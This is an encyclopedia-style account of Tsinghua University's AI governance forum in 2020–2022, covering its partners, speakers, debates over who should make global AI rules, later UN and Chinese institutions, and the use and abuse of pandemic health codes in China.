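# Tsinghua University's International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, 2020–2022

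## How the forum was set up and how its first three editions were run

The International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum is a yearly conference on the laws, standards, ethical principles and institutions through which governments and others try to steer artificial intelligence. Tsinghua University in Beijing started it in December 2020. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation that chaired a session in 2023, describes it as "arguably the most significant governance-focused AI conference in China". The forum most recently met in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 (Legal Daily, 2026). The organisers ran its first three editions, in 2020, 2021 and 2022, partly or wholly online during the COVID-19 pandemic.

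### The institute and its partners

Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) organises the forum. The university approved the institute in April 2020, eight months before the first edition. According to I-AIIG's *Overview*, it studies the theory and policy of global AI governance, aims to raise Tsinghua's academic influence and policy leadership, and provides "intellectual support for China's active engagement in this arena". I-AIIG invites foreign critics and UN officials, but it also works in support of a national policy, which matters because most accounts of the forum come from the institute or its partners.

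Xue Lan, a scholar of science and technology policy, heads the institute. English-language reports call him its dean, president or executive president. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister of China, was its honorary dean in these years and chaired Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Andrew Chi-Chih Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, chairs the academic committee.

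The main international partner was the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the UN's largest development agency, which works in around 170 countries and territories. UNDP organised two of the first edition's five thematic sessions, including one on the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the UN's 2030 targets on poverty, health, equality and climate (UNDP, 2020). Beate Trankmann, UNDP's representative in China, spoke at the opening of all three editions.

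On 16 June 2020, before the first AI forum, I-AIIG and CISS held a smaller session on "AI in the Post-Pandemic Era" at a special video conference of the World Peace Forum, a security conference that Tsinghua has hosted since 2012. Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin spoke for Tsinghua. The speakers from the United States were the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the ethicist Wendell Wallach and Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. CISS's *World Peace Forum Special Video Conference Holds Sub-Forum* (2020) records that the speakers then discussed the commercial use of AI in the pandemic, relations between China and the United States, and arms control with journalists and an online audience. Tegmark was on the AI forum's programme that December, and Wallach gave a keynote there a year later.

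### Dates, themes and formats

| Edition | Theme | Format | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–19 December 2020 | International AI Cooperation and Governance in the Post-COVID World | Hybrid, from Tsinghua | UNDP; CISS and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence each ran a session |
| 4–5 December 2021 | To Build a Balanced and Inclusive AI Governance System | Hybrid, from Tsinghua | UNDP and 15 others, among them university institutes in Munich and Cambridge |
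| 9–10 December 2022 | AI Governance and International Cooperation for a Resilient Future | Online | UNDP, UNESCO, UN Women, the International Labour Organization and 15 others |

In the hybrid editions some people sat in a hall in Beijing while others took part by live link or recorded video.

The organisers' stated reasons for meeting changed from year to year in I-AIIG's *About the Forum*. The 2020 version began with the uses of AI against COVID-19, such as diagnosis, contact tracing and facial recognition, and the worries these raised about privacy and discrimination. The 2021 version opened with floods, wildfires and lost ground on the SDGs, then turned to how AI could help without widening the gap between rich and poor countries. The 2022 version emphasised economic recovery and very large pre-trained models. It stays closest of the three to official Chinese policy, and also cited President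 Xi Jinping's proposals at the G20 summit a few weeks earlier and a position paper on AI ethics that China had just submitted to a UN meeting on conventional weapons.

Seven of the 15 bodies listed as partners alongside UNDP in 2021 were units of Tsinghua. The foreign ones were an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Center for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. In 2022 the three additional UN bodies joined, and the Cambridge centre was no longer listed. The forum's formal support therefore grew more within the UN system than among foreign universities.

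### The 2020 programme

I-AIIG's *Agenda* schedules the first edition from 9:00 to 22:30 Beijing time on the first day and until noon on the second. Officials were to speak first, with Qiu Yong, then Tsinghua's president, and Trankmann welcoming the guests and Wang Qinmin, a former vice-chairman of China's national political advisory body, opening the forum. Five keynotes were to follow, from three Chinese ministries, the UN Secretary-General's adviser on digital cooperation and the head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. The eight speeches were allotted 75 minutes, or about nine minutes each, which was enough to state a position but left no time for debate.

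The two-hour plenary was almost as full, with nine talks and one round of questions at the end. The first half covered the technology, and its speakers included Yao; Zhang Bo, a pioneer of AI research in China; and Yolanda Gil, a former president of the main international association of AI researchers. Fu Ying, Xue Lan and a foreign ministry coordinator for cyber affairs were among the speakers in the second half, which covered governance.

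Five thematic sessions made up the rest, and different bodies took charge of them:

- Tsinghua's own staff led the afternoon session on AI and COVID-19, which at three and a half hours was by far the longest.
- UNDP ran the evening session on the SDGs and, the next morning, one on international cooperation.
- CISS ran the session on international security.
- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, ran the last session, on the security and safety of data and AI.

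This division of labour helps explain why the forum could hold such different conversations in two days. The UNDP panels included speakers from Sri Lanka, Malaysia, India and South Africa, while everyone on the CISS panel was American or Chinese.

Distance also shaped the timetable. The Chinese hosts met in a lecture hall in Tsinghua's main building. TUSDG, the university's institute for the SDGs, reported that the UN adviser, Fabrizio Hochschild, and the ITU's secretary-general, Zhao Houlin, sent video messages. Hochschild's *Opening Remarks* (2020) began with greetings from New York. The security session started at 21:00 in Beijing, which is 8:00 in the morning in Washington, where three of its speakers worked at the Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation. Warren Hero, a South African panellist, was scheduled to give a pre-recorded talk in a session that began at 3:00 in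 the morning in Johannesburg. The last session had a keynote from Vincent Müller, a philosopher at Eindhoven in the Netherlands, where it was 3:30 in the morning when the session opened.

The 2020 agenda is good evidence of how the organisers designed the forum but weaker evidence of who spoke. It lists Xu Jing, director-general of the department of strategy and planning, as the science ministry's speaker. Yet Trankmann (2020), in her *Opening Remarks*, greeted a more senior figure, Vice-Minister Li Meng, together with the listed speakers from the other two ministries, and did not mention Xu. Reports on the opening by Tsinghua University (2020) and TUSDG both name Xu as the speaker, and TUSDG's wording suggests that Xu, too, may have appeared by video. Probably Xu gave the speech, and Li either attended without speaking or dropped out after UNDP's staff had drafted the greeting, but none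 of these accounts settles the question.

### What changed in 2021 and 2022

The second edition was larger and more public. Tsinghua University (2021) described three main plenaries, a special forum and seven thematic sessions, compared with one plenary and five sessions the year before. Topics included trust in AI across cultures, climate action, biased algorithms, international security and sustainable business. UNDP's *Tsinghua AI Forum* (2021) reports that the agency helped lead the sessions on climate, bias and unequal AI capabilities between countries. It led another on governing the Metaverse, a proposed network of shared virtual worlds that technology companies were then promoting heavily.

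According to Tsinghua University's announcement, *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2021* (2021), the five winning teams from a youth "bootcamp" competition on AI for the SDGs were to present their proposals on the second day, and the public could follow the forum live on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The forum again used recorded messages. In the United Nations' *Remarks at International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2021* (2021), Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, then running the UN technology envoy's office, apologised for missing the live event because of the time difference. Yao also spoke by video.

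The Chinese government sent more senior officials in 2021. Vice-ministers spoke for the science and industry ministries, whereas the 2020 agenda listed heads or deputy heads of departments. The foreign ministry's speaker at the 2020 opening came from its department of international economic affairs; in 2021 it was Ma Shengkun, deputy head of the arms control department. The evidence for who attended is stronger for 2021 than for 2020, because the officials Trankmann (2021) greeted in her *Opening Remarks* match those in the university's report.

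Much less is on record about 2022. The organisers' description and Tsinghua University's *Upcoming Event* (2022) both date from before the meeting, so they show little beyond what was planned. The best evidence from the event itself is Trankmann's *Opening Remarks* (2022). She greeted the same two vice-ministers and Ma Shengkun, along with Tsinghua's new president, Wang Xiqin, the UN's resident coordinator in China and the director of UNESCO's Beijing office. She said UNDP would anchor two sessions, on the future of work and on gender equality. Those subjects fit the arrival of the International Labour Organization and UN Women as partners, although she did not say what part either agency played. Claims about what the forum as a whole discussed in these years therefore rest mainly on evidence from 2020 and 2021.

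### Who spoke

Chinese officials opened each edition, and UN officials appeared alongside them. In 2020, the UN contingent included representatives of UNDP and the ITU, Thomas Davin of UNICEF, and Effy Vayena, who co-chaired a World Health Organization expert group on AI ethics. Many of the scientists came from Tsinghua, including Yao, Zhang Bo and Ya-Qin Zhang, dean of its institute for AI industry research.

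Companies were most visible in the 2020 session on COVID-19. The Chinese firms on the agenda included SenseTime and Megvii, both known for facial recognition, the delivery company Meituan and the ride-hailing company DiDi. Hsiao-Wuen Hon, who headed Microsoft's research operations in Asia, and Song Jiqiang, who headed Intel's in China, also took part. Foreign academics and policy researchers came mostly from the United States, Britain and Canada. They included Adrian Weller of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, and Rohinton Medhora, who led a Canadian institute for international governance and spoke in both 2020 and 2021.

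Few serving officials from other governments took part. The 2020 agenda lists one from Singapore's media and data regulator, one from a Malaysian government agency for the digital economy and an innovation counsellor from the Swedish embassy. Chinese ministers and diplomats set out their government's position, but nobody from the United States government or the institutions of the European Union was on the programme to respond. Americans at the security session, such as Brookings president John Allen, spoke as private experts, so the session resembled a track-two dialogue, an unofficial exchange between specialists and former officials.

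### Attendance figures and the written record

I-AIIG reported 70 guests and more than 200 participants online for the 2020 edition. The agenda lists close to 70 people, including moderators, so "guests" seems to mean the people on the programme. For 2021 the institute reported over 70 experts and other representatives from 20 countries, more than 500 participants in the hall and online, more than 160 news reports and 3 million views of the livestream. The university's report on the opening day also gives the figure of 500, but as a forecast, so the institute's final number may be either an actual count or a repeat of the forecast.

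The view count is a total over all the livestreamed sessions, so someone who opened several could be counted more than once. It does not measure how many people watched, how long they stayed or where they were. The announced stream was on Weibo, so the audience was probably largely Chinese, even though the forum's language that year was English.

The 160 news reports are equally poor evidence of independent attention. *Experts advocate international AI cooperation, governance* (Song and Luan, 2021), written for China Daily, follows the university's account almost word for word. Pandaily's *UNDP Supports Tsinghua University in Organizing Global Dialogue on AI Cooperation* closely reproduces UNDP's press release on the first edition. It even gives the release's date, 19 December, as the start of the forum, which had opened a day earlier. Reports like these repeat what the organisers chose to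 publish, so their agreement with the official accounts adds little evidence.

I-AIIG has also published an outcome report on each edition, but the publication dates are uncertain. I-AIIG's *Outcome Report* (2021), on the first forum, is dated March 2021, but according to the institute's summary of past editions, a white paper in Chinese and English came out during the G20 summit in October 2021. The institute may have finished the text in the spring and launched it at the summit. In the list of I-AIIG's *Research Reports*, the report on the 2021 edition is dated March 2023 and the report on the 2022 edition May 2024, which would be 15 and 17 months after the forums. The same list dates a draft summary of the 2023 forum to March 2023, nine months before that forum, so at least one of its dates is wrong.

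A later book, Xue and Guo's *Developing a Global Framework for AI Governance*, also covers 2022. It draws on the forum's discussions from 2022 to 2024 and arranges them in five chapters on research, ethics, safety, industry and sustainable development. Because it is arranged by subject, the book works better as a survey of the field than as a history of the 2022 online meeting, especially since the other two editions took place after ChatGPT had changed what such conferences discussed. Once travel was possible again, the forum met in person, in Hong Kong in December 2023 with HKUST as co-host (HKUST, 2023), and at the National University of Singapore in December 2024.

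## Who should make global rules for AI

The speakers whose remarks survive from these forums agreed that countries should cooperate on governing AI. They disagreed about who should make the rules, through which institution, and how uniform the rules should be across countries. Most had only a few minutes and rarely answered one another, so many of the disagreements emerge only from comparing their texts.

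### A new body or existing ones

In 2020, Fu Ying proposed "a very inclusive international governance committee" that would agree on norms through joint discussion and research, according to Zheng's South China Morning Post article *China-US relations*. In her published remarks, she did not specify who would appoint the committee, whether its members would represent governments, or whether its norms would be binding.

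Accounts of her remarks also put the idea in different contexts. In Zheng's article, it is part of an argument about AI weapons, and Fu wanted China and the United States, as the leading countries in the field, to build a governance system together. UNDP paired it with her remark that AI is not an issue "one or two countries can solve alone". Both accounts could describe the same plan if China and the United States began a process that others later joined. But countries that joined later would probably have less influence over the norms than the founders, and it is unclear how Fu meant to deal with that.

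Xue Lan spoke in the same plenary and started from existing institutions. In UNDP's version of his speech, cooperation on AI "can draw on existing global mechanisms", with countries first seeking common values and then developing principles and norms. In TUSDG's translation, AI can "learn from" such mechanisms. One can learn from an institution while designing a new one, so Xue may have been closer to Fu than the UNDP text implies.

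*Opening Remarks by Mr. Fabrizio Hochschild* (2020) made a fuller case for a UN role. He described a fragmenting digital world in which technology had become a battleground for the major powers, while 3.6 billion people, mostly in developing countries, were offline. Poorer countries also trailed in patents and expertise and depended on tools made elsewhere. He concluded that no single country or company could write guidelines for everyone.

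Hochschild acknowledged that several initiatives already existed, including the AI policy observatory of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments. But he complained that many such initiatives had no representation from the global South. The UN could bring everyone together, he said, and Secretary-General António Guterres had already proposed a "multi-stakeholder advisory body" on AI cooperation. China belonged to neither the OECD nor the Global Partnership, which may help explain why Chinese speakers also found a UN solution attractive.

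That body would have had only an advisory role. Hochschild listed possible forms of governance, from ethical principles and technical standards to regulation and taxation, but did not say which the UN should handle. He also saw a role for AI researchers themselves. Scientists had stigmatised some kinds of nuclear and biochemical research, and he suggested considering an oath for AI researchers like the one doctors take, an idea he credited to Max Tegmark and a UN panel.

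The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN published a shortened transcript of his speech, *How to maximize the benefits of AI while curtailing potential risks* (Hochschild, 2020). It omits the oath, the list of instruments and the advisory body, which was the only new institution he mentioned. It keeps his warning about mass surveillance for political suppression, so the editors do not seem to have cut the speech simply to protect the government.

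A year later the body was still a proposal. Maria-Francesca Spatolisano told the 2021 forum that Guterres had repeated the idea in *Our Common Agenda*, his report on the future of international cooperation, and had named AI as an area that might need more global regulation. According to UNDP, Xue Lan now applauded "the idea of building an international mechanism of cooperation within the UN system", probably in response to the Guterres proposal. Tsinghua University reported that Xu Xiaolan, a vice-minister of industry, offered to contribute "Chinese wisdom" to establishing international AI governance institutions, but it did not specify which institutions she meant.

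In its press release on the 2021 forum, UNDP went further and said the experts had "agreed" on the need for a global platform. As evidence for a central UN role, it gave only Xue's statement and a panel on unequal AI capabilities, which UNDP had helped to lead. This suggests that the idea had support at the forum, but not that the participants as a whole had endorsed it.

### Governments, companies and civil society

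UNDP described the platform as both "multilateral" and "multistakeholder". In a multilateral process, governments make the decisions, while a multistakeholder process also involves companies, researchers and civil society. An institution can combine the two, but someone has to decide whether companies may attend, advise or vote.

The clearest support for wider participation came from the UNDP session on international cooperation in 2020. Its panellists agreed that some form of AI governance was inevitable and that the process must include all stakeholders, including the private sector. However, the I-AIIG agenda for that session lists nobody from a government ministry or a university in mainland China, so the panel lacked people who might have defended a more state-centred model.

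Haoliang Xu, a senior UNDP official, gave practical reasons for the same view in his keynote (UNDP, *2021 Tsinghua University International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum*, 2021). He said that involving companies and civil society in UNDP's projects from the outset could build trust, expose risks such as discrimination and speed up the work. This experience is useful, but it comes from development projects, where the parties mostly want the same result, and it is harder to negotiate rules that restrict some of those parties.

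Trankmann (2022), in *Opening Remarks by Ms Beate Trankmann*, wanted the technology sector, governments and the media to develop a global framework and standards together. She gave the media a watchdog role and asked AI experts to explain their systems so that governments could regulate them better. Chinese officials spoke more about relations between states. In 2021 Wang Yongqing, a vice-chairman of China's national political advisory body, called for all countries to work together through "consultation, contribution and shared benefits", and Ma Shengkun of the foreign ministry said AI should abide by international law and the norms of international relations. Both said little about companies' role in making international rules, though neither argued for excluding them.

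The word "inclusive" made these positions sound more alike than they were. Fu used it for a committee whose membership she had not specified. Hochschild called for more inclusiveness, meaning a greater say for developing countries in decisions. Li Meng, a vice-minister of science, asked in 2021 for inclusive governance so that different groups would share the benefits of AI. A government could arrange that without giving any of those groups a vote. The 2020 panellists wanted companies to take part in the process, so a body made up only of governments would not satisfy them, though it could achieve Li's aim and address much of Hochschild's concern about the global South.

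### Agile governance and room to innovate

Xue Lan's main argument in 2020 was that AI developed very quickly, whereas rules had to pass through social procedures that took time. He considered this the biggest challenge, though he thought technology itself could solve many governance problems. He proposed "agile governance", which means revising rules quickly as a technology changes instead of relying on slow, fixed legislation.

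People outside China were discussing the idea too. Wendell Wallach, a 2021 keynote speaker, had discussed it in a May 2020 webinar, Carnegie Council's *Agile Global Governance* (2020). He also led the International Congress for the Governance of AI, one of the initiatives Hochschild had praised. The Congress's online session in March 2021, Carnegie Council's *Catalyzing Cooperation* (2021), dealt with how existing governance initiatives could work together, and Spatolisano gave the opening remarks. Some of the same people therefore brought similar questions to both the Congress and the Tsinghua forum.

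Speakers at the forum used "agile" in several senses. Li Meng wanted agile governance to balance AI development with safety and security. Haoliang Xu used the word to describe how UNDP learns from projects, such as a poverty-mapping tool in the Philippines that was faster and cheaper than traditional surveys. These uses are compatible, but only Xue's refers directly to the pace of rule-making.

Agile governance is also in tension with Xue's support for a UN mechanism. A body that consults "people from all countries", as Xue wanted in 2021, will usually move more slowly than a national regulator, which can amend its own guidelines in months. The international body could address this by agreeing on broad principles and leaving national regulators to revise the details, although Xue's reported remarks do not set out such a division.

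Others were more worried that rules would come too early. In 2020, Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, replied that if governments made no rules for AI, older laws would govern it anyway and could hold back useful applications. For instance, a law that allows only a named doctor to issue a diagnosis could block an accurate diagnostic program, even though the law was written without AI in mind. Khan's point means that having no rules is not an option, but it does not show that new AI rules would be better than old ones, since hasty new rules could do similar damage.

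Yeong Zee Kin, of Singapore's media and data regulator, gave the other keynote in Khan's session. He wanted countries to see how they could adjust existing policies and regulatory frameworks to support innovation. Both men were trying to make room for new uses of AI, but Khan favoured governance tailored to AI, while Yeong would first try to adapt existing rules.

Xue also argued for acting early because neglected small problems could grow until society rejected AI altogether. He said this in an interview about the ethical norms that China issued in 2021, on Schwarzman College's page *薛澜* (his name in Chinese). He compared innovation and governance to two wheels that had to move AI forward together. Trankmann likewise said in 2022 that governments should not over-regulate AI but must protect society from abuse. Few would disagree with either statement, but decisions are harder when a particular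 safeguard delays a particular product, and none of these speakers gave an example of a rule that would go too far.

### Common principles and regional variety

Yeong also asked for "acceptance of a variation of principles across regions and across social cultural norms". This would let the principles themselves differ, not only how each country applies them. Hochschild, by contrast, wanted international principles on the use of personal data to protect fundamental human rights such as privacy. If privacy is a universal right, a region cannot opt out of it on cultural grounds, although it may still choose how to protect it.

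By the 2021 forum, there was some evidence that countries could agree on common principles. Haoliang Xu welcomed UNESCO's new recommendation on the ethics of AI and noted that China was among its supporters. Unlike a treaty, however, a UNESCO recommendation does not bind governments, so agreement on its text is weaker evidence than agreement on rules with penalties would be.

In 2022, China called both for international standards and norms that countries could widely accept and for "fully respecting the principles and practices" by which each country governs AI. Governments can easily agree to this combination. But a global rule would matter most when a national practice conflicts with an international standard, and China's position did not cover what should happen then.

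### The 2022 programme and China's position paper

That formula comes from the Chinese central government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022). China submitted the paper on 16 November 2022 (Wang, 2022, *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence*), just over three weeks before the forum opened. The paper groups its recommendations under four headings.

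| Heading | Main recommendations to governments |
|---|---|
| Regulation | Establish ethics rules and accountability; plan for worst cases; apply "agile governance"; build systems suited to national conditions |
| Research and development | Require developers to keep AI under human control, avoid premature use where the consequences may be serious, and guard against bias |
| Use | Prohibit unlawful uses; evaluate products beforehand; improve the means of withdrawing consent to the use of personal data |
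| International cooperation | Share the benefits; let countries take part jointly in making rules; oppose "exclusive groups" and the obstruction of other countries' technology |

I-AIIG's programme for the 2022 forum names the same four areas in the same order and cites the paper. Given the citation, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, although the headings are broad enough that another conference might have chosen them independently. They also have a domestic precedent in China's 2021 ethical norms, which set out 18 specific requirements on management, research and development, supply, use and other activities (translated in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*). The organisers were probably using a scheme that Chinese policymakers first developed for domestic use.

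The previous year's programme used different language. I-AIIG wrote in 2021 that international cooperation was essential "to build consensus on common approaches to AI governance". UNDP's Trankmann used almost the same words in her opening speech, and either organisation could have drafted them. The difference between the two years suggests that the organisers drew on the language of both their UN partner and their government, and that the government's was more prominent in 2022.

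Personal connections suggest the same. Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI scientist who chaired a session at the 2020 forum, praised the position paper in a China Daily article, *China responsible on AI ethical governance* (Zeng, 2022), just over two weeks before the 2022 forum. Xue Lan now chairs China's National Expert Committee on AI Governance, according to Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance*.

This is good evidence that official policy shaped the 2022 agenda, but it isn't evidence that officials controlled what people said. Trankmann used her opening speech to call for media scrutiny of AI and announced sessions on work and gender equality, neither of which is a heading in the position paper. The programme also omitted the paper's line about exclusive groups, but quoted Xi Jinping's milder call for a "non-discriminatory environment" in science and technology.

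### What governments have since built

The UN has since created two institutions, and China has led the creation of a third. In October 2023 Guterres convened a group of experts to advise on AI governance. UN member states then promised a regular dialogue on AI in their 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly established the dialogue by resolution. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance was held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was open to all 193 member states, and delegations from 163 countries attended, along with more than 1,000 organisations from outside government, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

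The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from all five UN regions, presented its first report there. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the panel's co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they feared this would politicise its evidence. In 2020 Fu proposed writing norms, which neither institution quite does. The UN has separated the experts' assessment from the governments' discussion, and any binding rules would still need a further agreement.

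The consultations before Geneva drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A dialogue among governments alone might well have had different priorities.

Opinions of the first session were mixed. Tanner and colleagues report that at a private meeting of policy specialists later that month, more than one participant saw the session as the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

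China took a separate route. In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked countries to put equal emphasis on development and security, and in 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, with Guterres attending. The organisation is intergovernmental and outside the UN system, and its founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia, according to an AI-generated summary published by Caixin Global. It differs from the UN mechanism that Xue had supported in 2021, and it starts with far fewer members than the UN has.

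I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) describes an event the institute held for more than 300 people at the Shanghai conference that July. The event shows that the institute was still active in these debates, but not that its earlier forums led to the new organisation. Tanner and colleagues trace the Geneva dialogue to the Global Digital Compact and the Shanghai body to Li Qiang's proposal, and don't credit the Tsinghua forum with either.

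## AI in the pandemic, ethics and unequal access

The first forum's theme and longest session were about COVID-19. At the third forum, two years later, the UNDP-led sessions dealt with jobs and gender instead. In the months before the third forum, officials in one Chinese city had misused the country's best-known pandemic technology, so what speakers feared can be compared with what happened.

### The 2020 session on COVID-19

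I-AIIG titled the session "Role of AI in combating Covid-19: what are the lessons?" Its agenda lists four keynote speakers: Yu Yang, an assistant professor at Tsinghua; Effy Vayena of the World Health Organization's expert group; Xia Huaxia, chief scientist of Meituan; and Yang Fan, a co-founder of SenseTime. Vayena was the only one from outside Tsinghua and the Chinese technology industry.

The first of two panels was about technology already in use against the virus. Speakers from Microsoft, Intel and DiDi were to appear with Wang Jingjing of the Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs, a Chinese environmental organisation, and Kong Qiushi, deputy director of a district statistics bureau in Hangzhou. The second panel, on governing AI after the pandemic, had Jiang Yan of Megvii, the investor Jenny Zeng, Tokuchi Tatsuhito of a Tsinghua research centre, Adrian Weller and Rohinton Medhora.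 Most of the first panel had therefore helped to build or run the technology they were asked to assess. The two researchers from foreign institutions, Weller and Medhora, were both on the second panel.

TUSDG lists the session among those held, and Tsinghua University names Weller as a forum speaker, but neither reports what anyone said there. The best guide to the hosts' thinking is a study that I-AIIG published three months later.

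### The case for China's approach

I-AIIG's *AI in the War against Covid-19 in China* (2021) names no author. The text is dated March 2021, but I-AIIG's list of publications gives April. It does not mention the forum, and nothing shows that anyone presented it there. It cites a seminar on the same subject that the institute held on 21 November 2020, four weeks before the forum. Several of its case studies concern organisations that sent speakers to the COVID-19 session, including Meituan, SenseTime, Megvii and Wang Jingjing's institute, so the study and the session probably drew on the same contacts.

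According to I-AIIG, governments need AI in an emergency but lack the engineers and computing power to build it quickly, while companies have both but no legal authority to govern. China therefore divided the work, an approach the institute calls "integrative coordination governance". Companies and non-profit organisations looked for problems that AI could solve and proposed solutions. Government bodies decided whether to adopt them, and kept tasks that needed official authority, such as approving projects and mobilising staff. The companies then ran the technical side. Liaison offices, many of which had grown out of earlier traffic and security projects, passed information between companies and government.

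The main example is the health code, a phone-based system that gave each person a colour based on their infection risk and so controlled where they could go. It began with a team at Alipay, the payment service linked to the e-commerce group Alibaba.

| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| About 28 January | A team member suggests in a group chat that online reporting replace manual temperature checks in subway stations; design work starts that day |
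| 31 January | Alipay launches a health check-in system, the prototype |
| 4 February | The government of Yuhang, a district of Hangzhou, asks for a digital tool and approves the project |
| 5 February | The health code goes live |
| 6 February | A team from Hangzhou's police starts coordinating and improving the design |
| 11 February | Hangzhou launches its own code, which the province and the central government later approve and promote |

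The project went from the group chat to a system for a whole city in two weeks. I-AIIG took this chronology from Chinese media and an account by Alibaba's cloud research centre, so it partly reflects the company's own version. According to the study, the Communist Party committee's office in Yuhang owned the intellectual property in the district's code, and a civil servant there was its chief author, which suggests that officials did more than approve a company's idea.

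Other examples support the claim about speed. In each, an organisation reused something it already had, which is much faster than starting with a public tender. SenseTime and Megvii adapted their face recognition software to measure temperatures in stations and airports. Wang's institute, which already published environmental data on maps, had a district-by-district map of the outbreak ready by 27 January. Weibo, the social network, collected pleas for help from patients and passed them to the government.

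I-AIIG makes the larger claim that this cooperation brought the epidemic under control, but the evidence for this is thin. The case studies show how fast the tools appeared but do not estimate how many infections they prevented. The lockdown of Wuhan began on 23 January, before the Alipay team had started work, and the study cannot separate the lockdown's effect from that of the software. Stuart Russell gave a more modest assessment at the World Peace Forum session in June 2020, saying that AI could not solve the crisis by itself: "It's biology, medicine, public health and public policy" (Wang (2020), in *AI must play role in pandemic fight, experts say*).

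One of I-AIIG's claims is easy to check. During an outbreak in Beijing in June 2020, health authorities tested people in groups of five with one kit per group, and retested the members separately if the result was positive. The institute says this raised testing capacity by a factor of five. That would be exactly true only if no group ever tested positive. The first round uses one-fifth of a test per person. If a share *p* of the population is infected, the chance that all five members of a group are healthy is (1 − *p*)^5, so the chance that a group needs retesting is 1 − (1 − *p*)^5. Retesting costs one more test for each member. The average number of tests per person is therefore:

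1/5 + 1 − (1 − *p*)^5

When 0.1% of people are infected, pooling takes 0.205 tests per person, so testing capacity is 4.9 times as high. Capacity is 4.0 times as high when 1% are infected and 2.3 times as high when 5% are. Above about 28%, pooling uses more tests than testing everyone separately. The formula assumes that tests are accurate and that infections fall randomly across groups. If families are tested together, infected people are concentrated in fewer groups and the gain is somewhat larger.

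The "fivefold" figure was thus a fair approximation for screening a city with few cases, but pooling's advantage shrinks as an outbreak grows and more tests are needed. Pooling also requires no AI. I-AIIG includes it as an example of "algorithmic thinking" in government, a much broader category than AI.

According to the study, companies volunteered because their businesses depend on personal data, the law on AI was still unsettled, and they needed the trust of both the public and the state. I-AIIG says that Megvii and SenseTime, by helping to screen for fever, proved that collecting data about people's faces can create value for society. That goes too far. A machine can take someone's temperature without identifying them, so the screening supports the use of thermal cameras much more than it supports identifying people by their faces.

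### Privacy and the red codes

At the 2020 forum, Trankmann listed contact tracing among AI's uses in the pandemic and warned that AI's reliance on data could lead to abuse and privacy violations. Hochschild warned of mass surveillance, but neither speaker mentioned the health code. Hochschild also pointed out that e-commerce forecasts had failed when the pandemic changed how people behaved.

I-AIIG discussed privacy mainly as a reason for companies to earn trust. Its study does not cover what someone could do about a wrong red code. It treats the government's control over decisions as settled, and "the government" as one body with one purpose.

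Independent research gives a less orderly picture. *When Grid Meets Web*, a paper on social control during the pandemic, describes a sudden transfer of authority to urban subdistricts and neighbourhood organisations, which operate just outside the formal state. Wanshu Cong's *From Pandemic Control to Data-Driven Governance* compares the health code with Apple and Google's contact-tracing technology and examines contradictions in how China developed and used the code. If many local bodies helped run pandemic control, it mattered a great deal which officials could change a person's code and who checked those officials.

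In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan province shut their online services, and customers could not withdraw their savings. In June, depositors travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money. Chang and Luo (2022) report in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* that several depositors said their health codes turned red when they scanned in at the main railway station. A red code was supposed to mean infection or possible exposure, and it barred the holder from public transport and public places. Police removed depositors and sent them home, as Phoebe Zhang reports in *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished*.

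The city's disciplinary authorities announced their findings on 22 June. According to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, 1,317 depositors had received red codes, including 446 who had arrived in Henan and 871 who were elsewhere. Feng Xianbin, who ran the "social governance" department of Zhengzhou's epidemic command centre, had made the decision with his deputy, Zhang Linlin. Two other officials and a deputy manager of Zhengzhou Big Data Development carried it out. The authorities dismissed Feng, demoted Zhang and gave the other three demerits.

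This was close to the division of labour that I-AIIG had praised, with officials making the decision and technical staff carrying it out. It did not protect the depositors, because the officials themselves were misusing the system.

Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* notes that the findings did not explain how the officials had obtained the banks' customer data. One depositor said that four members of her household had also received red codes. Another, in Qingdao, said that her Zhengzhou code turned red, followed by her home city's code, although she had not travelled. If her account is right, the effects of the order reached beyond Zhengzhou. A lawyer told Sixth Tone that the penalties were internal Party discipline and that any legal liability still had to be decided.

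Chinese legal scholars openly criticised the officials in interviews with Southern Metropolis Daily, a Guangdong newspaper, which Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI translated. Wang Xixin, a law professor at Peking University, called the use of the codes against protesters "a simple and crude abuse of administrative power" and warned that it could damage trust in the whole system. Xu Ke, of the University of International Business and Economics, described the codes as an emergency power that should end with the epidemic. The newspaper's reporters had trouble finding out who was responsible. The provincial health commission referred them to the province's data office, which said cities assigned the codes.

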